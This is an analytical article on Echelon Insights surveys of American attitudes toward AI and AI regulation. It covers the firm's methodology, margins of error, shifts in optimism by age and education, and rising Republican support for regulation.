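# Echelon Insights surveys on American attitudes toward AI and AI regulation

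## Who does Echelon Insights survey, and how should its AI figures be read?

Echelon Insights is an American opinion research firm that polls voters and consumers, both for clients and for itself. It asked a national sample of voters about artificial intelligence (AI) in July 2023 and has asked about it repeatedly since. Its questions cover how people feel about AI, whether they use it and whether they want the government to regulate it. Most of these questions appear in omnibus surveys, which are regular surveys that cover many unrelated subjects. In December 2025, for example, voters answered questions about grocery prices, the 2028 presidential primaries and American strikes on boats in the Caribbean before giving their view of AI regulation.

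Kristen Soltis Anderson and Patrick Ruffini founded Echelon Insights in 2014, according to the firm's *Patrick Ruffini* profile. Both come from Republican politics. Ruffini held senior roles at the Republican National Committee and worked on George W. Bush's 2004 re-election, according to the firm's *our team* page. Georgetown University's *Kristen Soltis Anderson* page, from her 2022 fellowship there, describes her as a Republican pollster. She also writes opinion pieces for The New York Times.

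The firm's client list is more mixed than its founders' résumés. Georgetown's page mentions brands, trade associations and nonprofits alongside political clients, and one research director's biography names The New York Times, the drugmakers' association PhRMA and the energy group ClearPath. Echelon Insights says it also supports leaders in tech, though the page names no AI company. The firm also says the polling-analysis site FiveThirtyEight ranked it among the most accurate pollsters. That is a real credential, but it is based on election polls, which can be checked against vote counts. There is no such check on the share of Americans who want AI regulated, so the ranking is only indirect evidence that the AI figures are accurate.

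### The surveys that carry AI questions

Most of Echelon's AI questions have appeared in its voter omnibus. This survey runs about once a month with roughly 1,000 respondents and represents the likely electorate, the people Echelon expects to vote in the next election. The consumer omnibus covers adults whether or not they are registered to vote, and tends to focus on shopping, household finances and technology. In October 2025, its AI questions came between a block on weight-loss drugs and a block on data privacy.

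An outside client pays for a commissioned poll, which is usually about a subject the client works on. Echelon once surveyed Republicans about news publishers and big tech for the News Media Alliance, a publishers' trade group. Its commissioned poll on AI is from May 2025, when the advocacy group Common Sense Media paid for questions about a proposal in Congress to bar states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years (the state-law moratorium). A client with a position on the subject has an interest in the results, so the exact wording of a commissioned poll deserves more scrutiny than that of an omnibus.

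An omnibus can also carry outside questions, so it is not always clear which ones are Echelon Insights' own. In its *March 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), several items on the Iran war have codes beginning "QPuck", after the news outlet Puck, which posts its own copies of some Echelon results. The AI items have no such tag and appear under the heading "Core: AI module", which suggests that they are Echelon's own.

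### How the voter omnibus works

The March 2026 document and Echelon Insights' *December 2025 Omnibus Topline* (2025) both end with nearly the same description of Echelon's procedure. Echelon recruits online through Lucid, an exchange where research firms buy access to people willing to take surveys, and fills demographic quotas for registered voters. The survey runs only in English. Echelon uses opening questions to screen out anyone who is under 18, is not registered to vote, or whose household includes a journalist, market researcher or public relations worker. It later asks for birth year to catch people whose stated age does not match. It also deletes respondents who rushed, meaning they answered more than a third of their questions in less than a third of the median time.

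Echelon then uses respondents' names and ZIP codes to look them up in the L2 voter file, a commercial database of registered voters, and confirm that they are registered. Many polls instead rely on respondents to report their own registration.

Echelon then weights the answers so that underrepresented groups count for more. The weights cover gender, age, race and ethnicity, education, region, party and voting history, and the targets come from a turnout model that combines Census Bureau surveys with voter-file data. The tables in Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Survey* (2026) show the size of each group before and after weighting. Echelon interviewed 361 Republicans and counted them as 410, so the average Republican answer had a weight of about 1.14. The 406 Democrats counted as 363, an average weight of 0.89. The 143 voters under 35 counted as 174.

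The sample includes some unlikely voters. In March 2026, 5 percent of the weighted sample said they were not very likely or not at all likely to vote in the midterms.

Echelon publishes a topline, which lists each question with the result for the whole sample, and often crosstabs, which break each result down by subgroup. The topline is worth checking because it also shows who was asked each question. In December 2025 Echelon asked the whole sample which AI models they had used in the past week. In March 2026 it showed the same list only to the 764 respondents who said they use AI at least rarely, so the percentages from the two months are shares of different groups. The June 2026 crosstabs split the sample into 49 overlapping subgroups, and with that many, a few striking gaps will turn up by chance.

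### Which surveys asked about AI

The table below brings together the omnibus surveys and the Common Sense Media poll. Its entries come from Echelon's toplines and crosstabs, including *July Omnibus 2023* (2023), *October 2025 Consumer Omnibus* (2025) and *May 2026 Omnibus Survey* (2026). The January 2024 entry comes from the list of past releases on Echelon's *April 2026 Verified Voter Omnibus* (2026) page. The July and August 2025 entries come from James and Elbaum's article on the firm's site, *How Do American Voters Feel About AI?*, which also confirms that the August survey repeated questions from July 2023. A dash means there is no confirmed figure.

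| Field dates | Survey and population | Sample size | Margin of error (points) | AI subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 24–27, 2023 | Voter omnibus, likely electorate | 1,013 | ±3.9 | Feelings; helpful or harmful; effect on own life; regulation; AI and Hollywood |
| January 2024 | Voter omnibus, voters | – | – | How easily voters say they can spot AI |
| May 2025 | Commissioned poll for Common Sense Media | – | – | State-law moratorium |
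| July 2025 | Consumer omnibus, adults | – | – | AI platforms used in the past year |
| August 2025 | Voter omnibus, voters | – | – | Repeat of July 2023 questions on feelings, effects and regulation |
| October 27–31, 2025 | Consumer omnibus, adults | 2,007 | ±2.5 | Favorability; opportunity or threat; expected effects; use; trust in companies; policymakers; data centers |
| December 11–15, 2025 | Voter omnibus, likely electorate | 1,011 | ±3.8 | Reliability; use; helpful or harmful; regulation; effect of AI tools on prices |
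| March 12–16, 2026 | Voter omnibus, likely electorate | 1,033 | ±3.4 | Favorability and reasons for it; reliability; use; helpful or harmful; job loss or loss of control |
| May 14–18, 2026 | Voter omnibus, likely electorate | 1,008 | ±3.5 | AI as the country's biggest issue |
| June 11–14, 2026 | Voter omnibus, likely electorate | 1,012 | ±3.7 | AI as the country's biggest issue |
| July 2026 | Voter omnibus, voters | – | – | AI as the country's biggest issue |

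The last three rows reflect a change in a recurring question. In March 2026, Echelon asked voters to choose the biggest issues facing the country from a list of 15 that did not include AI. By May, the list had 16 issues, including AI. About 4 percent of voters picked AI as their first or second choice in both June and July, according to Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026).

The list may be incomplete because these voter surveys have not been checked for AI questions: those of June, September, October and November 2025, those of January, February and April 2026, and most of those between August 2023 and the spring of 2025. The surveys of May, June and July 2026 may also have asked more about AI later in the questionnaire.

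### What a margin of 3.9 points means

The margin of error is the range around a result within which sampling chance alone would usually keep it. "Usually" conventionally means 95 times in 100. For a simple random sample of n people and a share p, the formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The margin of error is widest when p is one half, and pollsters quote that widest value. For the 1,013 respondents of July 2023, the formula gives 3.1 points, but Echelon stated a margin of 3.9. A margin of 3.9 points corresponds to an n of about 630, so the survey was roughly as precise as a random sample of 630 people, some 380 fewer than Echelon interviewed.

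Weighting is the likely reason. Echelon explains in its later toplines that it adjusts the margin of error for the effect of weighting, and the same practice would account for the 2023 figure. When some respondents count for much more than others, the results depend on fewer people, which increases sampling error. The design effect measures this loss of precision as the actual sample size divided by the effective one, and here it is about 1.6. A common approximation, due to the statistician Leslie Kish, sets the design effect at 1 plus the square of the ratio of the weights' standard deviation to their mean. On that formula, a value of 1.6 means that the weights had a standard deviation of nearly 0.8 around an average of 1, which is a large adjustment. The March 2026 survey needed less weighting, since its margin of 3.4 points on 1,033 respondents implies an effective sample of about 830.

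Subgroups have wider margins of error because they contain fewer people. The July 2023 crosstabs list 398 Republicans. This is almost certainly a weighted count, because some cells show a count of zero but a share above zero, which is possible only if the counts were rounded from fractions. A random sample of 398 would have a margin of 4.9 points. If weighting reduced precision as much for Republicans as for the whole sample, their margin would be about 6.2 points. On the same assumption, the margin would be 6.3 points for the 388 Democrats and close to 9 for the 202 independents. A five-point gap between Republicans and independents in one of these surveys could easily be noise.

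Many of the AI results take the form of a lead, the share choosing one answer minus the share choosing the opposing answer. The error on a lead is larger still. Suppose everyone must pick "helpful" or "harmful", and chance puts two too many people in every hundred on the "helpful" side. "Helpful" is then two points too high, "harmful" is two points too low, and the lead is off by four. If nobody is unsure, the margin on the lead is therefore exactly twice the margin on a single share, or 7.8 points in July 2023. An "unsure" option softens this somewhat, because some of the error then falls on the unsure share. The general formula for shares p and q is

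margin on the lead = 1.96 × √((p + q − (p − q)²) / n)

where n is the effective sample size. If a quarter of voters were unsure, the July 2023 margin on a small lead would be about 6.8 points. James and Elbaum report that "harmful" led "helpful" by three points that month. On a margin like that, the survey cannot show which side was ahead.

The margin of error for a change between two surveys is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. A share must therefore move by about 5.4 points between July 2023 (±3.9) and December 2025 (±3.8) before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Very small shares have narrower margins than the headline figure. For the 4 percent who named AI as a top issue in June 2026, the margin is about 1.5 points rather than the headline 3.7.

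### Online samples, and voters against adults

This arithmetic assumes random selection, but Echelon Insights does not select respondents at random. People first have to sign up for online surveys and then come across this one, so nobody knows how likely a given voter was to enter the sample. Echelon labels the sample non-probability and describes its margin as "calculated the way it would be for a random sample".

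By contrast, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults from a panel recruited by probability methods. That survey has a design effect of 1.68, so it lost at least as much precision to adjustment as Echelon's did. But random recruitment gives readers a better reason to think that the people in the panel resemble those outside it.

Echelon's reliance on online samples matters more for AI than for most subjects, because everyone in them is comfortable enough online to fill in questionnaires. Weighting can correct the proportion of 70-year-olds, but it cannot make those who take internet surveys typical of those who don't, and none of the weighting variables measures familiarity with technology. The figures for AI use are the most vulnerable to this bias and are probably somewhat high. Opinions on regulation may be less affected, but there is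 no way to tell from the surveys alone. A larger sample would not help, since it would contain more of the same kind of people.

The voter and consumer surveys also describe different populations. Echelon asked both groups the same question about household finances, about six weeks apart. In October 2025, 24 percent of sampled adults said they struggle to pay for basic necessities, compared with 17 percent of the likely electorate in December. The electorate is also old, with 35 percent of the weighted December sample aged 65 or over. Since age is correlated with both AI use and feelings about AI, a difference between a consumer result and a voter result may come entirely from who was in the sample.

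The wording often differs as well. The October consumer survey asked which AI platforms people had used in the past 12 months, while the December voter survey asked about the past week. On favorability questions, adults in October could answer "unsure", while voters in March 2026 could choose "heard of, no opinion" or "never heard of" instead. Differences between the surveys could therefore reflect the changed questions as well as changes in the public.

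James and Elbaum combine results from two surveys when they suggest that younger voters' enthusiasm for AI may be related to their heavier use of it. The enthusiasm finding comes from the August 2025 voter survey, and the use finding comes from the July 2025 consumer survey. The idea is plausible, and they offer it only as a possibility, but two separate samples cannot show that the people who use AI are the ones who feel good about it. The voter surveys of December 2025 and March 2026 asked the same respondents about both, so a crosstab of use against outlook from either survey could test the idea.

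## How do Americans feel about AI, and who uses it?

Echelon asked voters three identically worded questions about their feelings and expectations for AI in July 2023 and August 2025. Opinion moved in AI's favor on all three. It is less clear whether people became more favorable because they had started using AI, or whether the shift lasted into 2026.

### The three questions

Echelon Insights asked voters, "How do you feel when you think about artificial intelligence?" and let them choose as many answers as they liked. The table shows the percentage who chose each option in July 2023.

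| Answer | All | Men | Women | Under 50 | 50 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 49 | 48 | 50 | 44 | 53 |
| Intrigued | 35 | 38 | 32 | 37 | 33 |
| Scared | 29 | 27 | 31 | 25 | 32 |
| Hopeful | 25 | 30 | 21 | 27 | 24 |
| Excited | 18 | 23 | 14 | 24 | 14 |
| Confused | 18 | 14 | 21 | 16 | 20 |
| Frustrated | 11 | 9 | 13 | 10 | 12 |
| Discouraged | 11 | 12 | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| Disappointed | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
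| Energized | 7 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Angry | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Satisfied | 6 | 8 | 5 | 12 | 2 |
| Content | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Other emotion | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Unsure | 10 | 8 | 11 | 8 | 11 |

Voters picked an average of about 2.3 words each, so many who were worried also felt something else. James and Elbaum report that by August 2025, the share choosing "worried" had fallen from 49 to 40 percent and the share choosing "scared" from 29 to 22 percent. Both drops are too large to attribute to chance, assuming the August survey was about as precise as the July one. James and Elbaum also report that the combined share feeling hopeful or excited rose, but they don't say by how much.

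The second question was whether, "on balance, artificial intelligence will be more helpful or harmful for humanity". Voters could answer helpful, harmful or unsure. The third was whether "artificial intelligence will make your life better, worse, or not affect your life", again with an unsure option. The next table compares the two surveys, in percent. A dash means James and Elbaum give no figure.

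| Group | Humanity, July 2023 (helpful / harmful / unsure) | Humanity, August 2025 | Own life, July 2023 (better / worse / no effect / unsure) | Own life, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All voters | 34 / 37 / 29 | Helpful ahead by 10 | 27 / 25 / 20 / 28 | Better ahead by 17 |
| Under 50 | 42 / 33 / 24 | 55 helpful, 29 harmful | 35 / 23 / 20 / 22 | 52 better, 18 worse |
| 50 and over | 28 / 40 / 33 | About level | 21 / 26 / 20 / 33 | – |
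| College degree | 35 / 35 / 30 | 52 helpful, 28 harmful | 32 / 24 / 16 / 28 | – |
| No college degree | 34 / 38 / 28 | Little changed | 24 / 25 / 23 / 28 | – |

Across the whole electorate, "harmful" went from leading by 3 points to trailing by 10, and the lead for a better life grew from 2 points to 17. Both changes are larger than sampling error would normally produce.

Some of the new optimists were probably undecided in 2023. In July of that year, 24 percent of voters under 50 were unsure whether AI would help or harm humanity. The August 2025 figures for that group leave 16 percent unsure, while the share answering "harmful" fell by only 4 points. Among college graduates, the unsure share fell from 30 percent to about 20. James and Elbaum say that older voters and those without degrees remained more likely to be unsure.

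### Which voters became more hopeful

Younger voters were more hopeful than older voters about AI's effect on humanity to begin with, and they still are. Voters under 50 went from a 9-point lead for "helpful" to a 26-point lead, a swing of 17 points. Older voters went from a 12-point lead for "harmful" to somewhere between a 3-point lead for "harmful" and an even split in August, a swing of 9 to 12 points. The August range is an estimate that assumes under-50s made up 38 to 44 percent of the sample, as they did in other Echelon surveys. The sampling error on a comparison of two such swings is more than 15 points, so the two age groups may well have moved by the same amount. The data on this question therefore don't support James and Elbaum's claim that the shift among older voters was "not nearly as pronounced" as among the young.

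Age 50 is also an awkward cutoff, because opinion in July 2023 divided at about 40. Voters in their forties answered the humanity question just as older voters did, with 28 percent saying helpful and 40 percent harmful. Among voters under 40, 50 percent said helpful and 30 percent harmful. The "under 50" row therefore averages two groups that disagreed. Figures that use 50 as the cutoff can't show whether the divide at 40 was still there in August 2025.

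Education made almost no difference in July 2023. College graduates split evenly on whether AI would be "helpful" or "harmful" to humanity, and voters without degrees leaned slightly toward "harmful". Two years later, graduates favored "helpful" by 24 points, while voters without degrees had barely changed their views. If these figures are right, most of the national shift came from graduates.

Men and women were as far apart as the old and the young, though the article doesn't mention this. In July 2023, 41 percent of men thought AI would be helpful and 31 percent thought it would be harmful, while 28 percent of women thought it would be helpful and 42 percent harmful. Men were also nearly twice as likely as women to expect AI to make life better (36 percent against 19). Black voters were more hopeful than white voters, with 43 percent saying "helpful" and 26 percent "harmful", compared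 with 30 and 39 percent of white voters, although the sample included only about 116 Black voters. Views hardly differed by party, with 35 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats saying "helpful".

### Who uses AI

Echelon's consumer survey of July 2025 asked adults which AI platforms they had used in the past 12 months. James and Elbaum report the results for three of them:

| Platform | Ages 18 to 49 | Over 50 |
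|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 56% | 25% |
| Gemini (Google) | 40% | 21% |
| Meta AI | 33% | 13% |

Younger adults were about twice as likely as older ones to have used each tool. Someone who tried ChatGPT once the previous autumn counts the same as someone who uses it daily, so the table understates any age gap in regular use.

AP-NORC's *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption* (2025), from the same month, also found that adults under 30 were by far the heaviest users of AI. Among all adults, 60 percent had ever used AI to search for information, 40 percent to come up with ideas, 37 percent for work, 34 percent to write emails and 16 percent for companionship.

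Use has grown quickly since. In May 2026, 65 percent of adults had used an AI platform in the past week, up from 52 percent in February, according to Edison Research figures reported by PPC Land (2026). Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 53 percent of voters use an AI tool at least weekly. Because these surveys cover different periods, the most reliable sign of growth is the change between Edison's two figures, which both measure use in the past week.

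### Does using AI make people like it?

James and Elbaum suggest that younger voters may be more enthusiastic about AI because they use it more. They base this on use and enthusiasm both being higher among the young, but that would also be true if youth caused each separately.

The published figures allow a rough test of whether ChatGPT use explains the age gap in outlook. In August 2025, the lead of "helpful" over "harmful" was at least 26 points higher among voters under 50 than among older voters, and ChatGPT use was 31 points higher. If use explained the whole gap, a 70-year-old user would be as hopeful as a 25-year-old user, and the same would hold among non-users. The lead for "helpful" would then have to be about 84 points higher among users than among non-users (26 ÷ 0.31). Given the results for each age group, users would have to favor "helpful" by about 63 points, and non-users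 would have to favor "harmful" by about 21.

A difference that large is possible but hard to believe. It would mean that about 77 percent of users say "helpful" and 14 percent say "harmful". The calculation applies a use figure for adults to voters and ignores how often people use AI, which may matter more than whether they have tried it. Even so, having used ChatGPT in the past year probably explains only part of the age gap.

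The timing also supports this. In July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release, the lead for "helpful" was already 21 points higher among voters under 50 than among older ones. Over the next two years, as use spread, that gap grew by only about 5 to 8 points, which is well within sampling error.

Young people's views also depend heavily on the question. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs, and that Gen Z was the generation most pessimistic about this. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) reports an Economist/YouGov poll in which 22 percent of adults under 30 thought AI would be good for the economy, compared with 17 percent of all adults. Young adults use AI the most, but they are at most slightly more optimistic about its economic effects than adults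 overall. Using AI might still make people more hopeful about their own lives without changing their expectations for the job market.

Cause could also run the other way, since people who like the idea of AI are more likely to try it. To separate the two explanations, a pollster would need to compare users with non-users of the same age, and preferably survey the same people before and after they started using AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center comes closer by breaking down its 2026 answers by AI use and by age. But the two breakdowns are separate, so they don't show whether 60-year-old users think like 60-year-olds who have never used AI.

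### Trust, jobs and specific risks

Echelon asked six consecutive questions about AI in July 2023, none of which covered trust, jobs or personal use. It asked about those subjects only in later surveys, so it has no 2023 baseline for them and cannot say whether trust has risen along with hope.

Echelon's 2023 survey covered some narrower disputes. Voters preferred proprietary AI models controlled by their designers over models whose source code everyone can see and use, by 44 percent to 29, with 27 percent unsure. Forty-seven percent opposed movies that digitally recreate living actors to make them look younger, while 28 percent were in favor.

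On copyright, 44 percent of voters said that content already free to read online should be free for training AI, while 30 percent said its owners should always be paid. The wording may have favored free use, because Echelon gave the websites' case in one sentence and then, just before voters answered, the critics' reply that payment would "stifle innovation". Younger voters sided with the owners more often (38 percent, against 25 percent of those 50 and over), even though they were more hopeful about AI in general.

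Evidence on jobs and trust comes from other pollsters. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) found that Americans expected AI to destroy jobs but that workers did not expect to lose their own. Echelon found a similar pattern in both 2023 and 2025, when voters were more hopeful about their own lives than about humanity. Quinnipiac found that trust in AI was still low in March 2026.

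In an April 2026 Fox News poll, 63 percent of voters said AI hurts privacy and 13 percent said it helps (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). On job creation, 56 percent said it hurts and 21 percent said it helps, and on the national economy the split was 42 to 27. "Hurts" led by only 5 points on people's daily lives.

### Did the optimism of 2025 last?

The best evidence would be Echelon's question about help and harm, which it asked again in December 2025 and March 2026. In its voter surveys from later in 2026, Echelon asked different questions about AI.

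When Echelon Insights asked voters in May 2026 to name the biggest issues facing the country, 2 percent named AI first and another 2 percent named it second. The results for AI were similar in June, when 46 percent ranked the cost of living among their top two issues. Voters under 50 were no more likely than older voters to pick AI. These results show that AI was a low priority, but they don't show whether people liked it, since a voter can dislike AI and still care more about rent.

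Echelon Insights' *August 2026 Verified Voter Omnibus* (2026) found that likely voters favored a ban on data centers near them by 52 percent to 33. When Echelon attached conditions on rate costs, property taxes and other offers, the balance flipped toward allowing them. Much of the opposition therefore seems to be about local costs, and the 52 percent is not a measure of opposition to AI itself.

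The most useful polls from other pollsters are those that repeat questions over time. Fox News found 56 percent of registered voters concerned about AI in 2023, then 63 percent in a December poll and 66 percent in a later one. The biggest increases were among women, voters without a college degree, Democrats and liberals. Quinnipiac's polls of adults, a year apart, also show opinion becoming more negative. More people in March 2026 than in April 2025 thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives and in education, even as more of them used it. A slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected. In both years, a little under half said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI (Quinnipiac University, 2026).

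Individual polls from 2026 also show mostly negative views. An NBC News survey of registered voters, reported by The Washington Times (2026), found in early March that 57 percent thought AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits, while 34 percent thought the opposite. Only 26 percent viewed AI favorably, and 46 percent viewed it negatively. In April, Fox News (2026) found that 54 percent viewed it unfavorably. The 8-point difference may reflect how the polls were designed rather than a change in opinion over seven weeks. More than a quarter of NBC's respondents held neither view, and a poll that gives people less room to be neutral will record more negative answers. The Fox poll also shows a party divide that was missing from Echelon's 2023 figures, with 53 percent of Republicans viewing AI favorably and 61 percent of Democrats viewing it unfavorably.

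Wording can also push the result the other way. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) asked about using AI "in science and technology", which is a more favorable context for AI than the job market. Forty-five percent agreed that it would make life better for the average person, and 35 percent agreed that it would make life worse. But 70 percent of the same people expected harmful unintended outcomes, and 52 percent expected valuable ones. They rated each statement separately, so many must have expected both.

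Lists of feelings are also hard to compare, because surveys offer different words. In spring 2026, YouGov's *AI* (2026) let adult citizens select any words that described their feelings about advances in AI. Of these, 54 percent chose "cautious", 47 percent "concerned" and 38 percent "skeptical". None of those words is on Echelon's list, so a cautious person would have had to choose "worried", "intrigued" or nothing.

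In February 2026, Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* (2026) found that 58 percent of voters said AI had made their lives noticeably different, while 34 percent said it had not yet done so. Echelon, by contrast, asked whether AI will make life better or worse in the future, and someone can find AI irritating now and still expect good things of it.

Other pollsters were already finding pessimism about AI in the summer of 2025, which complicates the idea that hope peaked that August and then fell. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), based on polling from April to August 2025, reports that most people did not trust AI to be safe or helpful, and that a growing share thought it was having a negative impact on the world. In YouGov's August 2025 survey, only 32 percent of adult citizens expected AI's effects on society to be positive, while "helpful"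 was ahead by 10 points in Echelon's survey that month.

Echelon's question may explain part of the disagreement, because it offers no middle option between "helpful" and "harmful" except "unsure". Its online samples may also contribute. If people who take internet surveys adopted AI faster than everyone else after 2023, Echelon's results would show a more favorable trend than the country's as a whole. The published tables can't confirm this. Still, opinion of AI worsened in both the Fox and Quinnipiac surveys, so any national optimism in 2025 had probably faded by the spring of 2026.

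## Do voters want the government to regulate AI?

Most voters say they do, at least when asked in general terms. Since July 2023, Echelon Insights has repeatedly asked voters whether they agree more that government regulation of AI "is necessary to protect the public interest" or that it "could do more harm than good for a new industry". In July 2023, 49 percent chose the first statement and 31 percent the second, with 20 percent unsure. By August 2025 the split was 59 to 27, according to James and Elbaum. Echelon Insights' *February 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) shows a still wider split of 65 to 22, with 13 percent unsure.

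The table compares the first two surveys by group, in percent. The August "unsure" figures are 100 minus the sum of the two published shares. A dash means James and Elbaum give no result.

| Group | July 2023 (necessary / more harm / unsure) | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All voters | 49 / 31 / 20 | 59 / 27 / 14 |
| Republicans | 38 / 41 / 21 | 57 / 31 / 12 |
| Independents | 46 / 29 / 25 | Smaller shift toward regulation |
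| Democrats | 63 / 21 / 16 | – |
| Under 50 | 46 / 36 / 19 | Support up |
| 50 and over | 52 / 27 / 21 | Support up |

In 2023, support for regulation varied more by party than by almost any other characteristic. It differed by no more than five points between men and women, between graduates and non-graduates, or among white, Black and Hispanic voters. City dwellers stood out at 59 percent, but more than half of them were Democrats.

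### Is the change larger than sampling error?

Support for regulation rose by 10 points between July 2023 and August 2025, and the lead for regulation grew by 14 points, from 18 to 32. Both changes are probably too large to be due to chance. James and Elbaum don't give a margin of error for August 2025, but it was 3.6 points in Echelon Insights' *July 2025 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2025) and 3.7 in Echelon Insights' *September 2025 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2025), so 3.7 is a reasonable guess. Combined with the 3.9 points for July 2023, that gives a margin of about 5.4 points on the change in support and about 9 on the change in the lead.

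The further rise to 65 percent in February 2026 is less certain, because the 6-point gain is only slightly larger than the margin of error of about 5 points.

Opposition may not have shrunk between 2023 and 2025, because the 4-point fall in the share choosing "more harm than good" is within the margin of error. The unsure share fell by 6 points over the same period, which is outside the margin. By February 2026, opposition was 9 points below its 2023 level, a drop too large to put down to chance.

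The Republican figures come from fewer people, so a change in them must be larger to be convincing. In 2023 the statement about harm led among Republicans by 3 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points on that lead, so the survey can't show whether Republicans leaned against regulation or slightly toward it. But the 19-point rise in Republican support, from 38 to 57 percent, is more than twice the margin of error of roughly 9 points for such a change, so sampling error is unlikely to explain it.

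Republicans also account for about three-quarters of the national increase, assuming they made up 40 percent of the August sample, as they did in July. Since total support was 59 percent, support among Democrats and independents combined must then have been about 60 percent, up from 56 percent in 2023. That 4-point rise is within sampling error.

### What the question leaves out

The question doesn't specify a law, a cost or a level of government. Someone who wants labels on AI-generated images and someone who wants a halt to AI development would both choose the first statement. A majority for that statement therefore shows support for regulation in general, but gives legislators little help in deciding what to pass.

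The two statements are also uneven. One is about the public interest and the other about an industry's interest, and few people will put an industry ahead of the public. People who oppose regulation because they think the government would do it badly, or that China would benefit, can't choose a statement that gives their reason. But the statement against regulation is easier to accept because it is worded more weakly: its claim is only that regulation "could" do harm, while the other's is that regulation "is necessary". It isn't obvious which of these differences matters more.

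Echelon used the same words each time, so unbalanced wording can distort the level of support but not explain a change in it, unless the meaning of a phrase shifted. James and Elbaum suggest that this happened with "new industry", because by 2025 AI may have seemed less new and so less in need of protection.

That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why Republicans moved so much more than everyone else. Democrats saw the same two years of AI development. They started at 63 percent, so they had less room to move, but more than a third of them had not yet chosen regulation.

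In a second question from February 2026, Echelon Insights asked the same voters whether they worried more about policymakers "not going far enough in regulating AI to prevent harm" or going too far and stifling innovation. This question didn't mention a new industry, and 59 percent worried more about too little regulation, while 24 percent worried more about too much. If the phrase "for a new industry" were still reducing support for regulation, the majority should have been larger without it, but it was slightly smaller. Other wording also changed, so this isn't a clean test. A clean test would give half the sample the original statement and the other half the same statement without the phrase.

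### Why did Republicans change their minds?

The change of president may explain why one party moved and the other didn't. Republicans may have been more willing to trust the government to regulate AI in August 2025, when Donald Trump was president, than in July 2023, under Joe Biden.

There is little sign that Democrats became less willing, as they should have if that were the whole explanation. Republicans moved toward regulation while their own administration argued against it, so they were not simply following their president. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from CISSM, a research center at the University of Maryland, reports that the White House had recently released an AI Action Plan that opposed regulating AI.

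Greater familiarity with AI is another possible explanation, since more people had used it by 2025 and might have formed firmer views of its risks. An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from June and July 2026 offers some evidence against this. Heavy AI users were the least likely to say the government had done too little to regulate AI, at 63 percent, compared with 71 percent of people who had not used it in the past month. If using AI made people want regulation, heavy users should have been the most likely to say this. However, people who already liked AI may have been more likely to become heavy users.

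The group of people calling themselves Republicans may also have changed slightly between 2023 and 2025. Their share of Echelon's sample stayed about the same, but some voters could have started calling themselves Republicans while others stopped.

Several kinds of evidence would help to separate these explanations:

- **Timing.** A reading from late 2024 would show whether Republicans had already moved before Trump took office. If they had, the change of president can't be the cause.
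- **Attachment to Trump.** In 2023, Republicans who mainly supported Trump split 35 to 40 on regulation, and those who mainly supported the party split 44 to 39. If trust in Trump's government drove the change, the first group should have moved further.
- **Past vote.** People who voted for Trump in 2020 split 38 to 40 in the 2023 survey. Following them would remove most of the problem of changing party membership.
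- **Other industries.** If Republicans also warmed to regulating banks or social media after January 2025, the cause probably has little to do with AI.

The first three need only crosstabs from surveys that repeat the question. The August 2025 crosstabs could resolve much of the second and third.

### How can voters be hopeful and still want regulation?

James and Elbaum found that hope about AI and support for regulating it both rose between 2023 and 2025. People can want regulation without expecting the worst. Someone can expect AI to help humanity partly because they expect the government to set rules for it. People already hold this sort of view about medicine. In YouGov's *Industry regulation* (2025), an August 2025 survey of adult citizens, 69 percent wanted more regulation of the pharmaceutical industry, though presumably most of them still take medicine.

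Many voters want AI regulated even though they don't expect it to harm humanity. In the February 2026 survey, 65 percent of voters thought regulation was necessary, while 39 percent thought AI would be harmful to humanity. Even if everyone who expected harm wanted regulation, another 26 percent of voters wanted it but thought AI would be helpful or were unsure.

In the 2023 survey, men were far more hopeful than women about AI's effect on humanity, yet 51 percent of men and 48 percent of women called regulation necessary. Gallup found that Americans want the United States to advance in AI and to keep rules for safety and data security.

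Another possible explanation for why hope about AI and support for regulating it rose together is that they rose among largely different voters. The growth in hope was concentrated among college graduates, while the growth in support for regulation was concentrated among Republicans.

By February 2026, support for regulation had reached its highest level yet, while the lead of "helpful" over "harmful" had fallen to 1 point from 10 in August. That drop is about as large as its margin of error, but another pollster recorded the same rise and fall in hope about AI. Napolitan News Service (2026) reports that registered voters who thought AI programs were good for America outnumbered those who thought they were bad by 1 point in June 2023 and 20 points in July 2025, but that the two sides were level in March 2026. Support for regulation seems to have grown both as voters became more hopeful and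 as they became less hopeful.

### Narrower disputes from 2023

Echelon's July 2023 survey also asked about disputes with more concrete choices. On these, voters didn't consistently favor restricting AI companies, and party mattered less.

Asked about open models just before the question on regulation, voters preferred proprietary models by 44 percent to 29. Men and women differed more than Republicans and Democrats did. Men were nearly even, at 37 percent for open models and 40 percent for proprietary ones, while women preferred proprietary models by 47 to 22. Republicans preferred them by 39 to 33 and Democrats by 46 to 28. Each answer option included a reason, but the published crosstabs cut both reasons off mid-sentence, so it is hard to judge whether the wording was fair. The preference for proprietary models could reflect a belief that someone should be in charge of the technology.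 It could also mean that many voters were unfamiliar with the term "source code".

On training data, voters preferred free use to always paying owners by 44 percent to 30. Besides giving the critics of payment the last word, Echelon favored the AI companies in several details of its introduction and answer options:

- Websites "argue" that they should be paid, but critics "point out" their objections. People point out things that are true.
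- The critics get reasons, while the websites get a demand without one, such as the cost of producing the content.
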